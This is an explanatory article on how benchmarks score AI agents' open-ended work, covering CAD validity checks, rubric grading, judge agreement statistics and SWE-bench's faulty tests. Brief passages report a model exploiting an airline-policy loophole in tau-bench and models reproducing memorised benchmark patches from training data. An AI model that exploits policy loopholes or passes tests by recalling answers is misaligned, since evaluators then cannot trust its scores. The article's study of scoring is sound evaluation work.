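# Scoring the open-ended work of AI agents with automatic checks and quality grading

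## What is scored and what kinds of criteria apply

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or design software. Agents now produce furniture designs, travel plans, financial models and working programs. Most of this work is open-ended, meaning that many different results would be acceptable, so nobody can grade it against an answer key. Instead, people who build benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) write programs to test whatever a program can test, and have people or other AI models judge the rest.

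Suppose a client asks an agent for a desk with a sliding drawer. The desk also has to meet requirements the client didn't state. Its parts have to touch, or it will fall apart. The drawer has to slide out without passing through the frame. A person has to be able to sit at the desk and write on it. The client would presumably like it to look good, too.

A program can check whether parts touch by measuring the gap between them, and whether the drawer slides by moving it outward in small steps and testing for overlap at each one. These requirements are hard constraints, which an output either meets or fails, like the budget limit on a travel plan. A program that tests whether an output meets a hard constraint is a validity check. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to score computer-aided design (CAD) models. Each check is a short piece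 of Python that inspects the finished shape and returns yes or no, and a design passes only if every check returns yes.

It is harder to compute whether the object serves as a desk, because a slab on four legs with a drawer could equally be a workbench or a kitchen table, and a grader has to know what people do at desks. Semantic grading means judging whether an output means, contains or does what the brief asked for. Aesthetic grading means judging how good the output looks or feels, and two careful people can disagree about that without either having made a mistake.

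These kinds of criteria differ in how a grader can decide them, not in how important they are. A more specific request can also change which kind a criterion belongs to. If the client had specified a height of 73 centimetres, part of "serves as a desk" would have become a measurement. Practitioners have arrived at a similar split. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the firm Descript grades its video-editing agent on three things: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well."

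### From brief to score

An agent benchmark consists of tasks, an environment for the agent to work in, tools it may use, and a scorer. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agent usually acts in the environment over several rounds and then submits an outcome. A method suited to the task, such as running tests or matching text, then determines whether the agent succeeded.

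An agent could build the desk by following the steps in *LMBuild*, a benchmark of buildable objects by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026). The agent receives the object's name and a reference image. It calls tools that fetch ready-made parts from a pool, create new ones, and put the parts in position. It then declares the joints (a sliding one for the drawer), the materials and an order of assembly. The submitted work is therefore a structured record. A program can pull the drawer out only because the record lists the drawer as a separate part and states how it moves. With just a picture of the desk, a scorer could judge little beyond its appearance.

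It also matters whether the scorer checks the transcript or the outcome. Anthropic defines the transcript as the full record of an attempt and the outcome as the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

When a program can't settle whether a criterion is met, a person or a model judge grades it. A model judge is a language or vision-language model that grades another model's output. Either grader may work from a rubric, a list of written criteria that the grader usually marks one by one as met or unmet. A rubric for the desk might include "a seated adult's knees fit underneath" and "the drawer opens toward the user". The benchmark may also include a reference output, an example of an acceptable result that a scorer can compare with new ones.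 Anthropic recommends writing a reference output for every task because, if it passes all the checks, it also proves that the task is solvable and that the scorer works.

The scorer then has to combine its verdicts into a number. Suppose a desk is scored on ten equally weighted criteria and fails only one, because its drawer jams against the frame. A plain average gives the desk 0.9. A gate, a rule that gives zero credit to any output that fails a required check, gives it 0 if the drawer check is required. Which score is fairer depends on whether a desk with a stuck drawer is close to what the client ordered.

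### Two ways to be wrong

A scorer can pass a bad output, which is a false accept, or fail a good one, which is a false reject. For example, an expert might inspect 100 submitted desks and find 60 good, and an automatic scorer might then grade the same 100.

| | Expert finds the desk good (60) | Expert finds the desk bad (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer passes it (64)** | 54 correct passes | 10 false accepts |
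| **Scorer fails it (36)** | 6 false rejects | 30 correct fails |

The scorer rates 64% of the desks as good and the expert rates 60% as good, but these figures are close partly by luck. Sixteen of the scorer's verdicts are wrong, and errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the total. The errors still matter to anyone using the scorer to choose a single desk, since 10 of the 64 it passed are bad.

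Both errors occur in well-known benchmarks. The airline tasks of tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents, include some requests that a good agent should refuse because they are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anthropic reports a false reject in tau-bench's successor, where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy. The model served the customer better than the task's author had planned for, but the scorer failed it. In another case, from a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, an agent could write a sound script and still fail because the tests checked for the file in a location that the task had never mentioned.

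False accepts are the easier of the two errors to find, because an evaluator can create bad outputs on purpose. For example, the evaluator can take a good desk and damage copies of it by raising the top off one leg, sinking the drawer into the side panel, or leaving out the rail. The mutation score, a technique from software testing, is the share of these damaged outputs that a set of checks detects, so checks that catch 17 of 20 damaged desks score 0.85. A high score alone doesn't show that the checks are good, since checks that reject every desk would score 1. Mallis and colleagues therefore also require their checks to pass a reference design, including copies that they have moved, rotated or resized. Even then, the score covers only the kinds of damage that the evaluator thought to include.

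Agreement between two graders needs a correction for luck. In the table, the scorer and the expert agree on 84 desks out of 100. But a scorer that handed out its 64 passes at random would also agree with the expert fairly often. Both would pass the same desk with probability 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384 and both would fail it with probability 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144, which makes 0.528 in all. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the graders cover:

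kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) would accept a model judge only if its kappa against human experts is at least 0.6. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and the desk scorer would narrowly meet it with 16 wrong verdicts in every hundred.

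Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two practising investment bankers independently marked 2,464 rubric criteria on work that agents had produced. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. After a senior reviewer resolved the disagreements, 66.3% of the criteria were judged met. A grader who wrote "met" beside every criterion without opening a file would therefore match about two thirds of the final verdicts but have a kappa of 0.

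### Why neither people nor answer keys are enough

Human verdicts are the standard here, but the most obvious obstacle to having people do all the grading is money. Dücker and colleagues drew their criteria from a benchmark of 100 banking tasks and could afford human graders for only 24 of them. A typical task in the benchmark has a rubric of about a hundred criteria, and each needs a grader who can read a merger model.

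Human grading also takes time. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), administrative assistants took about five hours to grade 47 school essays. By the study's rough estimate, a model judge was equally accurate at less than a thousandth of the cost in time and money. The assistants were not expert graders and the pilot was tiny, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model would fare against a good English teacher. Dev and colleagues treat experts as the best standard available but warn that human graders of any kind make errors.

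Speed matters even more when the grade is used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training shifts it toward whatever earned a high grade, so every attempt must be graded quickly. Some agent benchmarks ask people which of two results they prefer, which is enough to rank agents on a leaderboard. Dücker and colleagues observe that the vast majority instead aim to grade each result individually and automatically, because the same grade can then serve as the training reward.

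The simplest automatic method is to compare the output with a stored answer. This works when the answer is a date or a sum, but it is unreliable for a design such as a desk. If the reference design has its drawer on the left and the agent puts it on the right, both desks satisfy the brief, yet the agent loses points when their shapes are compared. Mallis and colleagues make this objection to the standard practice in their field, which scores a generated CAD model by its geometric distance from one reference model. A prompt rarely specifies every dimension, so many different shapes can be right. The same measure can also miss errors, since a hole in slightly the wrong place barely changes the distance. Dev and colleagues find a similar problem with text, where string matching is brittle when a good answer has unexpected wording or formatting.

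### Judges in Minecraft, tests for code

One early approach was to use human judges. Salge, Canaan and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)*, announced a competition to write a program that builds a settlement on an unfamiliar Minecraft map. Nobody had formal criteria for a good settlement, so the organisers appointed a jury. Salge, Green and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft*, report on the first round, in which eight judges explored the settlements that four entries built on three maps. They scored each entry from 0 to 10 on how well it adapted to the terrain, how well it functioned, what story it told and how it looked, with 5 representing the work of a naive human. The winner averaged 4.38. Seven of the eight judges ranked the same entry first, but the average correlation between two judges' scores was only 0.51, where 1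 is a perfect correlation. The organisers deliberately set no numerical criteria because they feared that entrants would optimise for the numbers. They also doubted that good numerical criteria existed. For example, a measure of spatial disorder is low for a perfectly regular grid and high for random rubble, but neither extreme makes a pleasant village. Judging by jury did not scale easily. The jury had 8, 11 and 8 members in the first three years, as *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation* (2021) records, while the number of entries reached 20 in 2021, according to *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022).

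Programs can be scored without a jury, because a scorer can run them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. One problem, reprinted in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), is to return the even digits between two given numbers. For 2 and 8 the answer is 2, 4, 6, 8. For 10 and 14 it is an empty list, since none of those numbers is a single digit. One programmer might write a loop and another might filter a fixed list, and both can pass, since the test runs the function and checks only what it returns. A program that mistakenly returns all even numbers passes on 2 and 8 but fails on 10 and 14, so the tests catch the mistake only if their author included a case like the second. Chen and colleagues also tried the older method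 of counting how many word sequences a program shares with a reference solution, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

A generation of agent benchmarks scored work by running tests. Dücker and colleagues group these as "verifiable domains", with SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, as the leading case. They criticise such benchmarks for gaining certainty by limiting the work to what a program can confirm. More recent benchmarks have moved into "semi-verifiable" domains, where some judgement is unavoidable and a rubric breaks it into small yes-or-no questions. The banking tasks are of this kind. Each takes a junior banker about five hours and ends in spreadsheets, slides and documents, and the criteria are as mixed as those for the desk. About 21% of the criteria mainly require the grader to recompute a figure from its inputs, which is close to a validity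 check. About 5% cover whether the required disclosures are there and whether the written claims fit the analysis, and about 16% concern fonts, colours, layout and branding.

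## Turning a design brief into checks that a program can run

To check a design, a program needs it in a form it can measure. In CADTestBench, the benchmark that Mallis and colleagues built around their checks, most agents submit a CAD program, which is a script of modelling steps such as drawing a circle, stretching it upward into a cylinder and cutting a hole. Running the script produces a boundary representation, or B-rep, which describes a solid's outer surface as a set of faces, the edges where faces meet and the vertices where edges meet, and records which of these adjoin. It also keeps the exact type of each face, so a round wall is one cylindrical face with a definite radius and axis. A mesh, the format common in games and 3D printing, approximates the same wall with many small flat triangles, so a program can't reliably count the cylinders in it.

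One of the paper's briefs is for a short, wide cylinder with a centred circular hole through its entire height. Suppose an agent makes the cylinder 100 mm wide and 20 mm high, with a hole 20 mm across. The B-rep then has four faces: a flat ring on top, a flat ring underneath, the curved outer wall and the curved wall of the hole.

### Checks as yes-or-no functions

In formal terms, each check is a function T that maps the finished shape m to 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the verdict on the design is the conjunction (logical "and") of all the checks:

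T(m) = T₁(m) ∧ T₂(m) ∧ … ∧ T_N(m)

Five checks would cover the cylinder brief fairly well:

1. The shape is a single solid.
2. It has exactly two cylindrical faces, the outer wall and the wall of the hole.
3. Those two faces share an axis.
4. A line along that axis meets no material.
5. The outer wall is wider than it is high.

Software engineers call this property-based testing. Instead of comparing a program's result on a chosen input with an expected answer, as an ordinary test does, a property-based test checks for something that must be true of any correct answer. None of the five checks specifies 100 mm, so a cylinder 60 mm wide and 30 mm high also passes, as it should, because the brief gave no dimensions.

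Checks like these need careful design, because a plausible test can pass a part that is plainly wrong. For example, another way to test whether a hole is centred in a disc is to compare the shape's centre of mass with the centre of the smallest box that encloses it. Computer geometry has small rounding errors, so the check needs a tolerance, which Mallis and colleagues want set in proportion to the size of the object. Suppose the tolerance is 1% of the disc's width, or 1 mm. If the hole is 20 mm off centre, the check still passes, because the hole removes only 4% of the disc and the centre of mass shifts by just 0.83 mm. Comparing the hole's axis with the disc's catches the mistake easily, since the two are 20 mm apart.

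Requiring a design to pass every check also compounds the errors of individual checks. CADTestBench has about 15 checks per brief. If each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing a good design, that design would pass all 15 only 74% of the time.

### How a model writes and repairs the checks

Mallis and colleagues started from CADPrompt, a collection of 200 CAD programs. Most of the shapes are simple, and 53% of the programs use only ready-made solids such as boxes and cylinders. Each program comes with two briefs, an abstract one that describes the shape in general terms and a detailed one that adds exact dimensions and proportions. The researchers used a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write checks for all 400 briefs.

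Claude receives the brief and a guide to writing checks with CadQuery, a Python library for building and measuring CAD shapes. It does not receive the reference program, because the checks should reflect the brief rather than one designer's solution. Claude decides which properties the brief specifies and writes checks for them, each with a message reporting what it found.

These first drafts need revision. On the abstract briefs, 97.8% of Claude's checks ran without a technical fault, but 9.4% of those rejected the reference design, which Mallis and colleagues treat as correct. Other models did worse. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 worked without the guide, barely half of its checks ran.

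Repairing the checks requires bad designs as well as good ones. GPT-4.1 creates the bad ones by mutation analysis, the technique behind the mutation score. It receives the brief and the reference program, changes the program so that the shape violates the brief, and adds a sentence explaining what it broke. Testers call these altered versions mutants. For the cylinder, one mutant has a hole that stops short of the full height, and another has several small holes instead of one. An automatic comparison discards any mutant whose shape barely differs from the reference.

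The checks then run on two groups of shapes. Every check should pass the reference design and its five moved, rotated or resized copies. At least one check should fail each mutant. The copies are there because Claude may have assumed a particular pose without noticing. If it wrote the fifth cylinder check as "the vertical extent is smaller than the horizontal extent", the check would fail a correct cylinder lying on its side. (For detailed briefs the copies keep their size, since the brief fixes the dimensions.)

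After each run, Claude gets the checks' messages and a description of any mutant they missed, but never the programs themselves. It then rewrites checks, adds new ones and removes bad ones. The loop ends when every shape gets the right verdict or after four rounds. The pipeline then removes any check that still fails the reference. In the cylinder example, the first set of checks missed two mutants. The final set caught every mutant, one of them through a new check that compares the inner and outer cylindrical faces.

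Some of the 5,937 checks in the finished benchmark probably still depend on pose. After repair, 97% to 98% of the checks passed the reference as drawn, but only about 90% passed its altered copies. The finished total almost exactly matches the number that passed the reference as drawn, so the pose-dependent checks do not seem to have been removed. They could fail a correct design that an agent lays on its side.

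The reference can leak into the checks in another way. One brief describes a three-step pedestal, made by drawing three stacked rectangles, each smaller than the one below, and extruding the outline into a solid. Its checks require exactly 10 flat faces and 24 edges. Those numbers fit a staircase, where the rectangles line up on one side. If an agent centres the rectangles instead, like the tiers of a cake, the solid has 14 flat faces and 36 edges. The brief allows this design, but the checks reject it. Claude may have pictured a staircase, but the numbers could also have come from the repair loop. When a check fails on the reference, it reports how many faces it found there, and the easiest repair is to copy that number.

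### Damaged shapes that still pass

The finished checks have a mutation score above 0.9 on the mutants, or damaged shapes, that guided the repairs. That score is inflated because the loop kept going until the checks caught as many of those mutants as possible. Mallis and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make a separate set of mutants that the repairs did not use. On these unseen mutants, repair raised the score from 0.552 to 0.730 for abstract briefs and from 0.641 to 0.787 for detailed ones, so the improvement was not limited to the mutants that guided the repairs. Even so, 27% of the unseen mutants for abstract briefs and 21% for detailed briefs pass every check.

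The share of passing designs that are bad depends on how many bad designs the agents submit, so it can differ from 27%. If 30 of 100 designs were bad and the checks missed 27% of those, about 8 bad designs would pass alongside the 70 good ones, so roughly one in ten passing designs would be bad. That may be tolerable for comparing two agents whose pass rates are far apart, but it is a poor basis for sending a single part to a workshop.

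The estimate also assumes that agents make the same kinds of mistakes as a model that deliberately breaks a correct program, and they may not. For example, misunderstanding the whole brief is a different kind of error from misplacing one hole.

Some of the mutants counted as misses may still satisfy the brief, because the automatic filter confirms only that a mutant's shape has changed, not that the new shape violates the brief. For example, if the hole in the cylinder is widened from 20 to 40 mm, the result still fits the abstract brief, so the checks should pass it. If the set contains mutants like that, the checks are better than their score. Someone would have to review the surviving mutants by hand to find out how many there are.

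### Similarity to a reference shape

Two measures of similarity to a reference design are common in CAD research. Chamfer distance works with points. A program samples points on both surfaces, finds the distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other, and averages the squared distances in both directions:

CD(A, B) = mean over a in A of min ‖a − b‖² + mean over b in B of min ‖b − a‖²

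Each minimum runs over the points of the other surface. Some versions leave out the squaring. Identical surfaces have a distance of zero, apart from sampling error. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the volume that both shapes fill divided by the volume that at least one of them fills, so identical shapes score 1.

The cylinder shows how badly such a measure can misjudge designs. Take the 100 by 20 mm version as the reference and compare four other shapes with it:

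| Shape | Meets the brief? | Overlap with reference | A check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as thick (40 mm) | Yes | 0.50 | None |
| Hole stops halfway | No | 0.98 | Line along the axis meets no material |
| No hole | No | 0.96 | Exactly two cylindrical faces |
| Hole 20 mm off centre | No | 0.92 | The two faces share an axis |

All three wrong shapes score much higher than the right one because overlap weights each feature by its volume. The brief's main requirement concerns a hole that takes up 4% of the disc, while the thickness, which the brief left almost entirely open, affects far more of the volume.

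The objection is weaker when the input determines the shape. A 3D scan has one right answer, and Mallis and colleagues note that researchers have long used similarity to score this kind of reconstruction. *CADBench* (2026), where models rebuild parts from meshes and rendered images, still includes Chamfer distance and two kinds of overlap among its six metrics. Fully dimensioned drawings and very detailed briefs also determine the shape. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) include a brief for a single metal plate with 86 named dimensions. Their volume measure gives full credit to a part within 0.1% of the reference and none at an error of 1% or more, so a missing hole would sharply lower the score. But they acknowledge that another component of the similarity score depends on how a surface divides into faces, so two identical shapes built through different steps can get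 different scores.

A CADTest inspects only the final solid, so a part can pass even if no engineer could easily edit it. Chen, Xia and Mao's benchmark requires a document from the CAD application FreeCAD with its modelling history intact, and its grader reads 78 of the plate's 86 dimensions from that history. This causes another kind of false reject, because a dimension can be correct in the finished plate but earn no credit if the grader can't find it in the history.

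### Agreement with human experts

The arguments so far imply that checks should be better than similarity. Mallis and colleagues tested this with five postgraduate researchers experienced in computer vision and CAD. Each inspected the same 125 designs, a random sample from the systems in the benchmark, and decided whether each design met every requirement in its brief. They did not know which system had made a design or what the checks had returned. The human verdict on each design was the majority vote.

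Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version that handles more than two graders) of 0.53, below the 0.6 that Wattamwar and colleagues would require of a model judge. The shapes were mostly simple and the question was yes or no, so much of the disagreement presumably comes from vague wording in the briefs, such as "short" for a cylinder.

The experts accepted 98 designs and rejected 27, so a scorer that accepted everything would be right 78% of the time. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. Pairing every accepted design with every rejected one gives 98 × 27 = 2,646 pairs. ROC-AUC is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the accepted design higher, with ties counting half. A metric that scores designs at random gets about 0.5, and one that always scores the accepted design higher gets 1.

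The checks scored 0.848, compared with 0.680 for a vision-language model that scored pictures of the designs and 0.674 for Chamfer distance. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, scored 0.59, not far above guessing. With only 27 rejected designs, the margin of error on the 0.848 is roughly seven points either way, but the checks lead the next-best metric by about 17 points.

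Two details limit what the result supports. The 0.848 is for the requirement score, the fraction of a brief's requirements for which every check passes, and not for the strict verdict, which a design fails if it fails any check. The experts were also told to treat anything the brief left open as the designer's choice, which is the principle behind the checks. That principle seems right when the brief states everything the client wants, but a client with unstated expectations, like the one who wanted a desk, might reject designs that both the experts and the checks accept.

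### One model in several roles

The method's weakest point is that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the checks, made the unseen mutants and competed as one of the design agents, finishing first.

The unseen mutants come from Claude, the same model that wrote the checks. Mallis and colleagues describe them as the work of a different model, but that model is different only from GPT-4.1, which produced the mutants that guided the repairs. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of error, it will probably neither write a check for that error nor create a mutant that contains it. The mutation score can't detect such a gap, so 0.730 and 0.787 may be too high.

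The other worry is that the checks may unintentionally favour Claude. When a brief is ambiguous, Claude as the designer may interpret it the same way Claude did when writing the checks, as with the pedestal. This should help Claude most on the vaguest briefs, but its lead was smallest there. When both agents could run their programs, read any error messages and try again, Claude passed 71.5% of the abstract briefs and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 69.5%. On detailed briefs, Claude passed 58% and GPT-5.2 passed 48%. These results are some evidence against favouritism, but they are indirect. A better test would be to have another company's model write a second set of checks and see whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

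The same question hangs over the paper's most practical result. Mallis and colleagues also let agents write checks for themselves while they worked. The agent produces a design and a set of checks, runs both and revises whichever is wrong. In one run the checks revealed that two parts which should have fused were separate solids, and the agent moved them until they overlapped. A further variant adds logs, which print measurements of the shape at intermediate steps. These are the pass rates:

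| Agent and briefs | Error messages only | Own checks | Own checks and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstract | 0.715 | 0.765 | 0.810 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, detailed | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.625 |
| GPT-5.2, abstract | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.515 |

Claude gained 9.5 percentage points on abstract briefs, while GPT-5.2 gained 0.5 points with logs and 2.5 without. Claude may be better at writing checks, since 98% of its checks ran in the trial of first drafts, compared with only 72% of GPT-5.2's. Or Claude's own checks may resemble the ones that later grade it, so that using them in effect prepares it for the grading. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

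Still, GPT-5.2 improved a little in every comparison, even though it isn't from the same model family as the grader. Measurements seem to help more than pictures, since giving GPT-5.2 four rendered views of its design left its pass rate on abstract briefs unchanged. The extra work is also inexpensive. Running GPT-5.2 through the benchmark cost about $25 with error messages alone and $36 with its own checks and logs.

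### Floor plans and machine parts

Similarity scores remain common and are easy to misread. For each of 50 apartments, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives an agent about 20 interior photographs and has it draw the floor plan. The scorer turns each plan into a graph, with rooms as points and doorways as lines, and compares it with the graph of the real apartment. Half of the score is Jaccard similarity, the number of room-to-room connections that the two graphs share divided by the number that appear in either. Another 20% compares how many doors each room has. The rest covers the overall density of connections (10%), the number of rooms (10%), the number of doors (5%) and orientation (5%). Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random baseline gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1.

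People score only 0.586 on this scale, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon scores 0.544 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.512. The tie is approximate because the human score comes from just 12 of the apartments.

A single mistake can lower the score sharply, so the human score of 0.586 does not mean that people get 59% of a floor plan right. Suppose a hall opens onto a living room, a bedroom, a bathroom and a kitchen, and someone draws everything correctly except that the kitchen opens off the living room. The drawing and the real plan share three connections out of the five that appear in either, so the Jaccard similarity is 0.6. One misplaced door therefore lowers the largest component of the score by 40%. The scoring is lenient in another way, because it accepts rotated and mirrored plans. A mirror image of the apartment loses no points, although it would be useless for deciding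 where to put furniture. People may be bad at this task, the photographs may not show every door, or the measure may penalize small mistakes too heavily. In any case, the human score is a better reference point for an agent than the nominal maximum of 1.

BenchCAD, a separate project from CADBench, is the nearest thing to a running scoreboard for mechanical parts. In *BenchCAD* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues assembled 17,900 parts from 106 families, such as wing nuts. According to BenchCAD's own page, version 1.0 scores shapes by voxel overlap, with no model judge. The program divides space into small cubes and compares which ones each shape fills. A May 2026 post introducing *BenchCAD* reported that models got the outlines of parts roughly right but lost the screw threads and rounded edges. These details take up so little volume that omitting them, like omitting the hole in the cylinder,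 barely lowers the overlap.

Scores have risen quickly since then, and by September the leading models were close to the top of the scale, according to *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026). A harder version 2.0, in which agents build parts and assemblies from dimensioned drawings, followed in October. Version 2.1 also has agents wire circuit boards. In November, *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 on version 2.1 when it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running agents. Fable 5.1 had scored 0.444 in the same configuration. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 with BenchCAD's standard software, but the benchmark's organisers warn against comparing results across different software or between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

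The like-for-like rise from 0.444 to 0.835 is large. It is also better evidence of skill than the same rise would be on briefs like the one for the cylinder, because a dimensioned drawing leaves little room for valid alternatives. Scores on other benchmarks are lower. In September the best system on Parametric CAD Bench v3, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 61% overall and 85% on the tasks that start from drawings. These averages don't show how many of the parts a machinist could use as they are, since a part with one missing hole can score the same as a part with every dimension slightly off.

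## Scoring programs with test suites

HumanEval consists of short, self-contained functions, but programmers usually change a few lines in a project of many thousands, and the change has to fix one thing without breaking the others. Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023 to test this kind of work, and later coding benchmarks have copied much of its grading method.

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and the history of changes to them. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A programmer who has fixed a bug submits the edits, called a patch, in a pull request. A maintainer then reviews it and decides whether to merge the patch into the project.

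### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from merged pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each task, the agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It explores the files, edits them and submits a patch. It does not see the tests or the original human patch, which serves as the reference output.

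The scorer applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The verdict is a conjunction, as it was for the CAD checks:

resolved = (every fail-to-pass test passes) ∧ (every pass-to-pass test passes)

An agent's score is the share of tasks it resolves.

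OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an issue reporting that Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked each name against a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human fix replaced the dollar sign with a symbol that matches only at the very end. An agent could do the same, or it could add a separate rule that rejects names ending in a line break. A fail-to-pass test would submit such a name and require an error, so either patch would pass. A patch that rejected every username would also pass that test, but would fail any pass-to-pass test that submits an ordinary name.

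The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human patch, so they resemble a mutation analysis with only one damaged version, the original bug. They may miss other mistakes. The pass-to-pass tests can also miss mistakes. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the scorer runs only the tests in the files that the human pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

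SWE-bench Verified, the version that most AI companies came to report, is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the 500 and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django. As Brand and Denain note, filtering for clear issues with matching tests favours small, isolated bugs, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could design a new system. Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the repository. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom version of that software.

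### Testing an application from the outside

SWE-bench's tests can call a function by name because the project already exists. An agent that builds an application from scratch chooses its own function names, files and screens, so nobody can write such tests in advance. Dementyev and Turner (2026), in *The Agents on Rails Files*, describe this problem in a benchmark for Ruby on Rails, another framework for building websites. They treat the finished application as a black box. The tests operate it through a web browser, as a user would, or send it network requests if the brief specifies the request format.

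Suppose two agents are asked to build a chat application. One labels its button "Send" and the other uses a picture of a paper plane. A test that looks for a button labelled "Send" would fail the second application even though it works. The evaluator could specify the label in the brief, which makes the test reliable but takes a design decision away from the agent. Or the test could look for any control that submits the text box, type a message as one user and confirm that a second user receives it. This test accepts both designs but is harder to write and more likely to go wrong on an unusual page. Dementyev and Turner argue that tests must allow for such differences, because real users rarely specify every label. To check that a test passes working applications and fails broken ones, an evaluator can run it on several working designs and on a copy that never delivers the message.

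The problem is smaller if the agent has to copy an existing program. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the agent receives a program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has six hours to write new code that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, another agent with access to the original source code wrote tests of the program's behaviour, and the benchmark kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. The tests can compare output exactly because the original program determines the correct output, and they don't restrict how the agent organises its code. But a test that the dummy fails can still miss a subtle error.

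*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses a language model to edit either the tests or the code for each submission until details such as function names match. The scorer then runs the tests as usual. This should prevent false rejects over a name, but the verdict then also depends on which differences the model treats as superficial. If the model edits away a real fault, the result is a false accept.

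### Tasks with faulty tests or descriptions

Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to confirm particular fixes, so the tests can depend on details of those fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

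The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a specific detail of the original solution. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The human patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem without using that name, the tests crash before checking anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One human pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but only one of them was in the task description. Agents often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

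The 138 tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% the year before, after examining 40 tasks that leading agents couldn't solve.

Faulty tests do more harm when a model has seen the answers, because a test that depends on hidden details favors a model that has memorized the original patch over one that works out a valid patch of its own. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of these tasks needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the username task, reproduced both the description and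 the human fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, compared with 500 in SWE-bench Verified, all in Python, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended the benchmark on 23 February 2026, but later that year it audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results of the audit.

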